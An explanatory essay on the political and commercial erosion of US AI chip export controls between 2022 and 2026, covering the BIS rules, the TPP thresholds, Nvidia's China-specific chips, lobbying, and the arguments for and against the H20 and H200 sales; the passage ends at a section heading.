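# The political and commercial erosion of US AI chip export controls, 2023 to 2025

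## How the United States controls exports of AI chips

AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic needed to train and run artificial intelligence models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones, above all to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the restrictions, decides who may export, and enforces the rules. Between 2023 and 2025 the government tightened these controls, suspended some of them, bargained over others, and agreed to allow sales of certain chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. In November 2026 it tightened some of the controls again.

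Observers disagree about why the controls loosened and whether loosening them was a mistake. Some hold that the controls were still keeping powerful chips scarce in China when politicians yielded to pressure to loosen them. Others think Chinese engineering and smuggling were defeating the controls anyway. The dispute depends on details of the rules, including the calculations that determine which chips a company may export.

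### Why chips are the point of control

An AI model requires data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms travel as files, which a border agency has little hope of stopping, but computing power comes from hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual case for controlling computing power: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, a government can keep chips from a buyer, and operations per second roughly measure what the buyer can do with the chips.

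Large models need many chips. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2,788,000 chip-hours, or about 318 years on a single chip. That total excludes the hundreds of experiments that came before, as Gregory Allen noted in *DeepSeek*, his written testimony to the House Science Committee on 8 April 2025. American clusters are far bigger. In June 2025 the Colossus fleet at Elon Musk's xAI had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 of the newer GB200s, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that argues against such sales.

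The American company Nvidia designs all of those chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and Allen reports that shortages of TSMC capacity have held back Nvidia's growth. The finest chip patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which China cannot make or, because of export controls, import. When Allen testified, only one Chinese plant, run by the manufacturer SMIC in Shanghai, had a working production line for 7-nanometre chips. IFP estimated China's 2025 output of AI chips at 1 to 4 per cent of American production, assuming the United States and its allies keep their controls on chipmaking equipment.

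Because a few firms supply most of the world's AI chips, a rule that binds only those firms can cover most of the supply. The commercial loss from the rule also falls heavily on them, and on Nvidia most of all.

### The legal machinery

BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations, which include a list of controlled items, each with a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. Listed items can still be exported, but exporters need a licence (government permission to ship an item to a named buyer) for certain destinations. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that the United States restricts only a small percentage of its technology exports to China.

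The standard that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to review licence applications matters as much as which products need a licence. BIS normally refuses applications under a "presumption of denial", may approve them under "case-by-case review", and normally approves them under a "presumption of approval". The October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, sets a presumption of denial for China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, and a presumption of approval for most other places where it requires a licence. An administration can change the flow of chips by moving a product from one standard to another, without changing any technical limit.

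Controls based only on geography would be easy to avoid, since a Chinese company can buy through a subsidiary in a third country. BIS cited public reporting that Chinese firms were doing this when it widened the rule in 2023. According to Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023), the rule extended license requirements to 44 countries and to any company worldwide whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country.

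The Entity List restricts exports to named foreign organisations that BIS regards as a threat to US security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply them, often even with goods that would not otherwise require one. Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities* records that BIS added 13 Chinese entities on the day it issued the October 2023 rules. Listed organisations can evade the restrictions by buying under other names. Allen told Congress that TSMC had made a "strategically significant quantity" of chips for the Chinese company Huawei, which ordered them through shell companies.

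US export controls also apply to chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims jurisdiction over a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment derives from them. Nearly every advanced chip factory relies on American tools, so the rule covers TSMC's output in Taiwan as well as Nvidia's shipments from California.

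For years the controls did much less to restrict remote access, the use of chips in another country's data centre over a network, in which only data crosses a border. In October 2023, BIS described Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad and asked cloud providers for comments on possible rules. A licence requirement aimed directly at remote access followed in November 2026.

All these provisions are agency rules, so BIS can rewrite them without a vote in Congress. It usually issues them as interim final rules, which take effect before it has addressed public comments. BIS defended this speed by arguing that six months' notice of the 2022 controls would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. It can loosen controls even faster. In May 2025 it halted the AI Diffusion Rule with just an announcement. That rule, issued in January 2025, sorted all countries into three tiers of access to chips.

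### The October 2022 rule and the chips that slipped under it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022 and gave military reasons for them. It argued that models trained on such chips could help China design weapons and make faster battlefield decisions. The policy also had a commercial aim from the start. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists three aims: to deny China advanced AI chips, to stop it from making or finding substitutes, and to limit the harm to American firms by letting them keep selling less advanced products. The third aim requires regulators to decide which chips are too powerful to sell.

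The measure that BIS uses for this line is total processing performance (TPP). The October 2022 rule already contained the idea, and the 2023 rule gave it its name and a cleaner formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, so the industry counts it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Manufacturers' data sheets already include that doubling, so one can multiply the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest product counts. The calculation excludes speeds that a chip reaches only by skipping zeros in the data.

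The limit in October 2022 was a TPP of 4,800. A chip reaches it with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The H100, Nvidia's upcoming chip at the time, performs 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

That is more than three times the limit. But the 2022 rule applied only if a chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). A chip with full processing power but slower connections was therefore legal to sell. Connection speed matters because training a large model means splitting the work among thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another.

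Officials had foreseen this possibility but misjudged how soon it would arrive. According to Allen, who cites unnamed government sources, they expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. They also assumed that Nvidia would need several years, as usual, to develop a new product that met only one of the two tests. But Nvidia did not need a new design. It builds spare circuits and connections into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture by blowing fuses, and it used the same method to slow the connections on finished A100s, the generation before the H100. The resulting chip, the A800, had the same processing power as the A100. The H800 was the corresponding version of the H100, and its TPP was still 15,832.

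Nobody has published how many A800s and H800s went to China. Allen calls the number enormous and cites Nvidia's disclosed sales to China, which exceeded $9 billion between 31 October 2022 and 31 October 2023. That total covers everything Nvidia sold there, so it is an upper limit on revenue from the two chips. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, IFP estimates that customers worldwide had installed 900,000 H100s and H800s combined by the end of 2023, which gives a rough upper limit on the number of H800s.

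The slower connections did make training less efficient. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that Chinese companies needed two to four times the computing power for the same results. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* interprets this as a reference to training on H800s instead of H100s. Engineers could reduce the inefficiency, though. Many of the techniques in DeepSeek's V3 suit chips with limited connections, and Allen accepts that a model of V3's quality can be trained on H800s alone.

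Former officials told Allen that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, about ten months before the correction in October 2023. BIS spent part of that time on ordinary rule-making, which included answering 43 public comments and consulting its technical advisory committees on new limits. Sales continued throughout, though by this account the government knew that its main control was not working as intended.

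### The October 2023 rule and the H20

On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test. From then on, the licence requirement covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and the H800.

A limit on TPP alone would have left another way round. A buyer could order a larger number of smaller chips, each below 4,800, and connect them into an equally powerful cluster. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced circuitry. Small, efficient chips score high on this measure even when their total performance is modest. The rule combines the two figures in two bands for data-centre chips:

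- An exporter needs a licence if TPP is 4,800 or more, or if TPP is at least 1,600 and density at least 5.92.
- In a weaker band, an exporter to China may instead notify BIS and wait up to 25 days to learn whether the sale may go ahead. This band covers a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Most chips for gaming and other consumer uses escape both bands as long as their TPP stays below 4,800.

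Nvidia again had a product ready. On 9 November 2023, eight days before the rule took effect, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that the company had samples of three new chips for China. The strongest was the H20, a cut-down H100. Its speed and density can be compared with the rule's limits. The speeds below come from IFP, and the H20's density comes from *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024), a report on the hardware news site TweakTown. The H20's density of 2.9 implies about 817 square millimetres of circuitry. The H100 and H200 use the same processor die, so their densities can be calculated from the same area.

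| Chip | Trillion operations per second, 8-bit | TPP | Performance density | Position under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | about 19.4 | Licence required |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | about 19.4 | Licence required |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No licence or notice required |

The H20 was almost the strongest chip that Nvidia could build without falling under the rule. Its TPP was 32 points, or 1.3 per cent, below the weaker band's threshold of 2,400, which it would have reached with 300 trillion operations per second instead of 296 trillion. Its density was about 9 per cent below the limit of 3.2, but the same performance on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have exceeded that limit. Raising the TPP above 2,400 was hardly an option, because a chip that powerful stays out of the weaker band only if its density is below 1.6. That would take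 more than 1,500 square millimetres of circuitry, nearly twice what the H20 has.

The new limits greatly reduced the TPP of the chips that Nvidia could export. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared Nvidia's best chip of 2025 with the best one it could have exported under each set of limits. The best chip would have had 3.54 times the TPP of the exportable one under the October 2022 limits, and 23.6 times under the later limits, which kept the 2023 thresholds for processors. Analysts often add up different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), and an H20 counts as about 0.15 H100e.

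TPP does not measure how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. That speed usually matters more than calculating speed for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers and is one of the two main jobs AI chips do. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, but it moves 4.0 terabytes per second, while IFP's figures imply about 3.4 for the H100. Patel and colleagues found the H20 more than 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models, and IFP's *The H20 Problem* argued on that basis for blocking it. The 2023 rule closed the loophole that had allowed exports of the A800 and H800 but left another for chips suited to inference.

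### The main turns, 2022 to 2026

The rules changed repeatedly after October 2023. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the dates for the AI Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule. Saleem reported in *House CCP Committee's Chair* that the United States required a licence to export the H20 and later eased that requirement.

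| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS issues the first controls on AI chips for China | BIS |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS drops the connection-speed test and adds performance density | BIS |
| December 2024 | BIS extends the controls to high-bandwidth memory | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
| 15 January 2025 | BIS announces the Foundry Rule, a white-list system for advanced chip production | Allen |
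| April 2025 | The government requires licences for H20 sales to China | Saleem |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
| July 2025 | The government eases the restriction on the H20 | Saleem |
| November 2025 | President Trump declines to allow exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China | IFP |
| December 2025 | The government approves H200 sales to selected customers for a 25 per cent fee | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
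| January 2026 | BIS allows case-by-case licences for the H200 and AMD's MI325X | IFP |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |

### Political failure and technical failure

An export control fails politically when the government relaxes it, does not enforce it or trades it away while the control is still keeping the item scarce for its target. It fails technically when the target obtains equivalent computing power or capability even though the government keeps the control in place and seriously enforces it.

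To show that an export control failed politically, one needs evidence that the government weakened it while China was short of chips. Relaxing a control after the shortage has ended does not count as a political failure. The government might soften its licence policy, suspend a rule or refuse to fund enforcement. Signs of a shortage in the same months include laboratories that cannot get enough chips, buyers who pay smugglers and domestic factories that cannot fill their orders. Chinese executives have also described shortages. CSIS quotes Liang as saying in July 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that bans on advanced chips were. In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, called limited computing resources the most severe problem. Executives may have their own reasons to complain, so their remarks are stronger evidence when production and purchase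 figures support them.

The controls would fail technically if Chinese factories made chips of comparable performance in comparable numbers, or if Chinese laboratories kept pace with American ones for a sustained period on the computing power the controls left them. A single good model does not meet this standard. DeepSeek's V3 is also weak evidence of technical failure, because DeepSeek says it trained the model on H800s, which Nvidia could freely sell to China until the 2023 rule.

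The A800 and H800 fit neither definition well, because the 2022 rule did not cover them. BIS had not relaxed the rule, and China had not overcome it. The gap was a design error, and it became partly political once officials understood it and sales continued. Smuggling is harder to classify, because it counts towards technical failure when chips get past a well-funded and determined agency, but towards political failure when the agency is neglected. Allen told Congress that it was giving BIS "grossly inadequate resources" for its task, so it is risky to treat every smuggled chip as proof that controls cannot work.

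The term "political failure" also doesn't imply that a decision was unwise. A government may have good reason to give up a control that works if it gets something more valuable in return or if the control costs its own industry too much.

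## The case that the controls failed politically while they still worked

Several former officials and analysts at security think tanks argue that powerful chips were still scarce in China when Washington began to loosen the controls, and that it loosened them for reasons that had little to do with whether they worked. Some AI safety researchers want governments to keep the ability to slow AI development, and worry that slowing it becomes harder as chips spread.

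In December 2025, just after President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, Chris McGuire made the technical half of the argument in *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council, wrote that the H200 was more than six times as powerful as the H20, the best American chip then available in China. The two chips' TPP figures support this. Huawei planned nothing better than the H200 for at least two years, and its published schedule showed its 2026 chips performing worse than its best chip at the time.

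David Feith, a former senior director at the National Security Council, called the controls "biting" in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026). He cited Chinese executives' complaints of shortages, Beijing's objections, and Chinese buyers' efforts to smuggle chips. Smuggling is the best evidence of the three because it is expensive and risky, although every chip that arrives also eases the shortage. It was still going on when the policy changed. On the morning of the H200 announcement, federal prosecutors in Houston publicised the disruption of an operation to smuggle H100s and H200s to China, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*.

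### Why a few firms can outweigh everyone else

Those who think the controls were working explain their loosening by who gains and who loses from it. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire weighed "modest commercial gains for a handful of US chip companies" against help for China's military, a smaller American lead, and stronger Chinese competition for every other American technology company.

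The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why the smaller group often wins such contests, and his dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) summarises the theory. When a group shares an interest, every member benefits from a political victory, including those who did nothing to win it. A member who acts alone receives a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten identical members but only a millionth in a group of a million, where a rational member does nothing. The member with the most to gain may still find it worth acting alone, while the others benefit for free. Nvidia is in roughly that position among chipmakers, and the January 2026 relaxation also covered an AMD chip.

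A little arithmetic makes the imbalance clear. Suppose a relaxation is worth V to a firm, and lobbying at a cost of c raises the chance of getting it by p. Lobbying pays if

p × V > c

Suppose the same relaxation costs the public L in total, shared equally among N people. One person, whose opposition would lower the chance by q at a cost of d, gains by opposing it only if

q × L / N > d

In a hypothetical case, a firm would gain $5 billion from a decision that would cost 330 million people $100 each, or $33 billion in total. If the firm can raise the chance of that decision by ten percentage points, it can profitably spend up to $500 million doing so. A citizen who can lower the chance by one in a million would expect to save a hundredth of a cent. The loss is more than six times the gain, yet only the firm has a reason to act. The imbalance is greater for chip sales because the revenue comes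 at once, while the harm would come years later and nobody can reliably estimate it.

The economist George Stigler applied this reasoning to regulators in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He held that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Political parties need votes and money, which an industry can supply, and voters who each lose a little have no reason to find out. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier lorries where farmers owned many of them, where railways competed with them less, and where the roads were better. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheeled lorries, but only a quarter for six-wheeled ones.

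Writers now call this idea regulatory capture, although Stigler never used the phrase in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket says he "overclaims" in his most famous line.

The theory fits chip controls imperfectly. Stigler wrote mostly about rules that industries sought, such as import quotas, whereas the government imposed chip controls on an unwilling industry. He also expected organised opponents to weaken, delay or prevent such favours. American AI and cloud companies could oppose chip sales to China because they compete with Chinese buyers for a limited supply, though they may hesitate to fight a supplier they depend on.

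A bigger difficulty is that Nvidia had as much reason to resist in 2022 and 2023, when BIS tightened the rules at its expense, as in 2025. A constant interest cannot by itself explain a change of policy. Rhodium Group described the change as Nvidia's move from "chief target to the chief influencer" of American technology controls, and noted that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House on 10 July 2025, days before the government eased the restriction on the H20. The view must therefore also rely on how few people had to agree.

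### How a control becomes something to trade

Because BIS can rewrite the rules without a vote, a company that wants them loosened has to persuade the president and a few advisers. At a briefing on 9 December 2025, published as CFR's *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race* (2025), Rush Doshi, a former China official at the National Security Council, attributed the H200 decision largely to lobbying inside and outside the administration. He said the president had probably made it with a few aides in favour and much of his government opposed. Doshi was inferring this from outside, and nobody has published a record of the deliberations.

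Congress can overrule such a decision only by passing a law, which needs a two-thirds majority in both houses if the president vetoes it. In late 2025 supporters of the controls tried to add the GAIN AI Act to the annual defence bill. It would have given American companies first refusal on chips bound for China. McGuire told the briefing that the attempt came very close to succeeding but failed. Lawmakers then proposed the SAFE Chips Act to write the existing limits into law, but Trump announced the H200 sales before they had passed it.

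Officials who can grant exceptions to export controls can also charge for them. McGuire said that earlier administrations had judged chip exports on national security grounds, while this one treated them much more as commercial transactions. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested using the model in other industries, asking "why not expand it?" Such a deal gives the government a financial interest in sales that its regulators should be ready to refuse.

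China could bargain for exceptions too. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington had promised to resume H20 sales as part of a deal over Chinese magnets, according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025). Bessent called the H20 control "a negotiating chip", Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported, although a month earlier he had denied to Congress that the trade agreement was a quid pro quo. Washington also imposed and then lifted restrictions on chip-design software during the same talks, which The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table* took as an early hint that technology controls were negotiable. Feith also cited the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one. The administration shelved it after Beijing threatened to retaliate.

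Doshi rejected the idea of a bargain, saying that Washington had released both the H20 and the H200 without any request from China. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, read the H20 decision as part of an exchange over rare earths and market access. Either account would make the decision a political failure, since Washington gave up a control on a scarce item. But Olson's theory explains the decision only if companies persuaded Washington to make it. If China's hold over rare earths did so instead, the remedy is more to find other magnet suppliers than to limit chipmakers' influence.

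Critics of trading away the controls expected each concession to encourage China to seek another. Doshi noted that after Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, Washington offered the better H200, which taught China to hold out for more. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, McGuire's colleague at CFR, argued that China had learned that the United States backs down under pressure, which weakens any future control. McGuire recalled that before 2022 allies had asked why they should stop selling China chipmaking equipment if it could buy American chips. He warned that renewed chip sales would revive that objection and put at risk the equipment controls that keep Chinese production low.

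Executive discretion can tighten controls as well as loosen them. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced new restrictions on remote access. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the department relied on the 2018 export control law to skip prior notice and comment. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive whose former company is suspected of diverting chips. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quoted the Wall Street Journal's view that the affair was influencing policy. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). If so, the department could have issued the rule earlier but held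 it back for diplomatic reasons.

### A forecast that the controls would last

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, released online in July 2025) that the controls had "such bipartisan US support that they will continue for the foreseeable future". He also thought it highly likely that the United States and its allies would strengthen them. Washington eased the restriction on the H20 in the same month the paper appeared online, and eased the restriction on the H200 in December.

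Belfield was right that the controls had support in Congress. In June 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised the administration in the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026) for blocking chip sales to Chinese companies abroad. By November the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, and senators had proposed several others. But Belfield wrongly inferred that this support would protect rules that Congress does not write. It could prevent a repeal by legislation, but not a change in licensing policy.

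Stigler argued that the political system acts on strong preferences and tends to "disregard the lesser preferences of majorities and minorities". This helps to explain the gap, since many members of Congress may favour strict controls without caring enough to fight a president over them.

The forecast was partly right, because Washington kept its ban on selling Blackwell chips to China and tightened other rules in 2026. Still, the loosening damages Belfield's larger plan. He proposed an international agreement under which countries could import advanced chips only if they accepted safety inspections of their AI development. The offer of chips gives a country little reason to accept inspections if it can get the chips by paying a fee.

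### What a later government could undo

A government that loosens a control can tighten it again, and how much the loosening matters depends on what happens in between. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, offers a way to think about this. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI. He lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how easily they could reverse each one. He rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible. These four bear most directly on chip controls:

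| Development | Reversibility | Effects on other developments |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies gain political influence | Reversible | Worsens society's dependence on AI and states' refusal of inspections |
| Governments cannot track existing hardware | Difficult | Worsens the effects of better algorithms; may lead to dangerous models |
| Algorithms keep improving | Almost impossible | Worsens the effects of training spread across many sites; may lead to dangerous models |
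| Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | May lead to its release |

Barnett says that hardware spreads through "legitimate channels" as well as smuggling, and he cites a May 2026 Reuters report that the United States had cleared H200 sales to ten Chinese companies. He does not link this spread to company influence, by which he means AI developers lobbying against restraint rather than a chipmaker seeking export licences. But if lobbying wins such licences, its effect on the spread of hardware is hard to reverse, even if the companies' influence is not. A stricter rule stops new shipments but leaves delivered chips where they are, so the total shipped during the loose periods matters more than how strict the rule is before and after them.

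Delivery is therefore the important moment. Feith testified that China had received no H200s as of April 2026, so for at least four months Washington could have withdrawn its approval with little loss. How the chips reach China also matters, because licensed sales leave records that a later government could use to find them, while smuggling may leave none. Neglecting enforcement can therefore do more lasting damage than openly selling the same number of chips.

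Belfield points out, as a reason to worry less, that chips go out of date within years or even months, so a country that loses access to new ones soon falls behind the leaders. Barnett, however, is concerned with a fixed level of danger, and by that measure old chips become more useful. He cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a cluster 27 times too small to train a dangerous model today would be large enough in three years.

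Blaming chip sales for algorithmic progress itself would go too far. Barnett treats untracked hardware as worsening the consequences of that progress, not causing it, and Belfield accepts that a shortage of chips encourages engineers to find methods that need fewer of them.

### What would show the view to be wrong

Evidence that Chinese factories or smugglers had already made up most of the chip shortage by mid-2025 would refute this view. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that weak AI regulation in general persists because it serves "powerful interests", but also reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. A reader could therefore accept the political explanation and still doubt that China was being held back. Supporters of the controls reply that computing power is the better measure.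 Feith put Nvidia's best chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's.

The case also depends on computing power being strategically important. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told a House committee in 2026 that nobody in 1962 would have considered licensing rocket technology to Moscow "just for business returns". He assumed that AI chips are as important as rockets were. McGuire conceded at the CFR briefing that the sales would be logical if AI turned out not to be a very strategic technology.

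The claim about motive is harder to test. Records showing that officials had studied the H200, judged the risk acceptable and only then approved the sale would count heavily against it. So would evidence that Nvidia's success was unrelated to its access to the White House. The company lost when the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, when Trump refused to release Blackwell chips that November, and when the rules tightened a year later. A theory of concentrated interests has to explain those defeats as well as the victories.

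Trump's own preferences might also explain the erosion. Doshi recalled that Trump, in his first term, had offered to lift controls on the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE to protect a trade deal. If his preferences are the main cause, the erosion should stop under a president with other priorities. If the main cause is the incentives Olson and Stigler described, it should recur under presidents of either party, and similar erosion should appear in older technology controls that involved neither Trump nor Nvidia.

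## The case that loosening the controls was sound policy

Defenders of the relaxations still wanted some limits on chip sales to China. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that the United States should always have the best chips, and have them first. *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, also opposed selling China the best chips. Both men argued that selling weaker chips would help the United States more than it helped China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made narrower claims about how few chips had gone to China and how old they were.

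### Keeping Chinese developers on American technology

Huang's main argument concerned CUDA, the Nvidia software platform that programmers use to write for its chips. Moving their work to another maker's chips takes effort. He told Patel that half the world's AI developers are in China. If they keep working on Nvidia hardware, the models they release will run best on it, and countries that adopt those models will want American chips too. Chinese laboratories matter especially because they publish many of their models for anyone to download. Huang likened Nvidia's position to that of x86 and ARM, two processor designs that are hard to displace because so much software depends on them.

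Patel replied that years of selling Teslas and iPhones in China had not locked anyone in, and that Chinese carmakers and phone makers now dominate. He added that Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Huang answered that switching takes a lot of work, and that customers in the Middle East or the global south will choose whatever works best out of the box. He may be right about those customers, but the Chinese developers who most worry Washington work in large laboratories, which are best able to switch. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, Dmitri Alperovitch, who supports the controls, called the idea of making China addicted to American technology "ridiculous".

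Huang also warned that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. Later that month DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model, which it had adapted for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huang's warning was hardly a prediction, though, because Reuters had already reported in February, as Baptista noted, that DeepSeek was giving Huawei early access to the model and withholding it from American chipmakers, despite having worked closely with Nvidia before. DeepSeek did not abandon Nvidia altogether. According to *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), DeepSeek's engineers had verified their method of dividing the model's work among chips on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware.

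V4 complicates both sides' arguments. DeepSeek had built its earlier models on Nvidia chips but still moved to Huawei. Huang could fairly answer that DeepSeek had little reason to move until Washington began cutting off its supply.

### Denying Huawei a protected market

A ban on American chips leaves Chinese buyers with Chinese suppliers, whose extra sales pay for better products. In May 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent since the start of Joe Biden's presidency. He said the controls had given local companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster (Arab News, *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a ‘failure’*, 2025). That July, Sacks defended the H20 decision by saying the United States should not "hand Huawei the entire Chinese market", Wccftech reported. He also thought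 strict American rules were pushing other countries towards Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware.

The argument draws on an older principle of export control policy, foreign availability, which holds that a government gains little by withholding a product that the buyer can get elsewhere. Rhodium Group described the Biden policy as "freeze-in-place" because it held China to a fixed level of chip performance. Once Huawei passes that level, it has the Chinese market for more powerful chips to itself. Trump's officials preferred a limit that could rise as Chinese chips improved. They let Nvidia sell the H200 partly because they judged that Huawei already offered systems of comparable power, according to TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. One of these systems, the CloudMatrix 384, links hundreds of processors to make up for the weakness of each.

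Patel put a difficulty to Huang. If Nvidia would beat Huawei because its chips are better, how could Huawei simply replace them under a ban? Huang replied that buyers without a better choice take the only one they have. That explains how Huawei gains customers, but it leaves open how much computing power a sale adds to China's total. Suppose American companies sell China an amount of computing power S, and Chinese chipmakers sell d units less for every unit of it. China's total then rises by

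S × (1 − d)

If Huawei has chips it cannot sell, d is close to 1, and American sales take revenue from Huawei while adding little to China's computing power. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, d is close to 0, and American sales at first take nothing from Huawei and add their full amount to China's computing power. They could still win customers Huawei would have served later, once it had more capacity.

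By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). An H200 equals one H100 by TPP, so full delivery would have added roughly 880,000 H100e if d were 0, or 440,000 if d were one half. Huang told Patel that China had plenty of chips, which implies a high d, but Patel cited estimates that China could produce only a tenth as much computing power as the United States, which implies a low d. The strength of the protected-market argument therefore depends heavily on Huawei's output.

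### What happened when Washington allowed the sales

Sacks's plan also depended on Beijing letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips. Days before Trump approved the H200, Huang said "We have no clue" whether China would accept it, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Boss to China*. Four days after the approval, Sacks said China was rejecting the chips. TTNews quoted him as saying that taking market share from Huawei had been "part of our calculation" but that the Chinese government had "figured that out". According to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026), a Commerce official told Congress on 24 February 2026 that Nvidia had sold none. Nvidia later shipped some, but in November it described the shipments as limited and said it had stopped them.

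The argument for loosening the controls was wrong in its forecast that American chips would win back the Chinese market. Companies were interested, since Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese-linked firms, nearly four times what BIS approved. The plan relied on a better product winning the market, but the Chinese government could decide what its companies bought.

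Opponents of the controls can reply that Beijing refused American chips because of Washington's earlier restrictions. *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from the Brookings think tank, argues that the United States blocked the H20 after Chinese companies had come to rely on it, so Beijing expected the same with the H200. On this account, loosening the controls was sensible but came too late. But the commentary's own comparison with payment cards weakens that case. In the early 2000s, China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic market while a local network, China UnionPay, grew strong enough to compete. Mastercard processed its first domestic transaction there only in 2024. No American ban had provoked that exclusion, so Beijing might have protected its chipmakers even if Washington had never restricted exports.

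### Whether lost sales weaken American research

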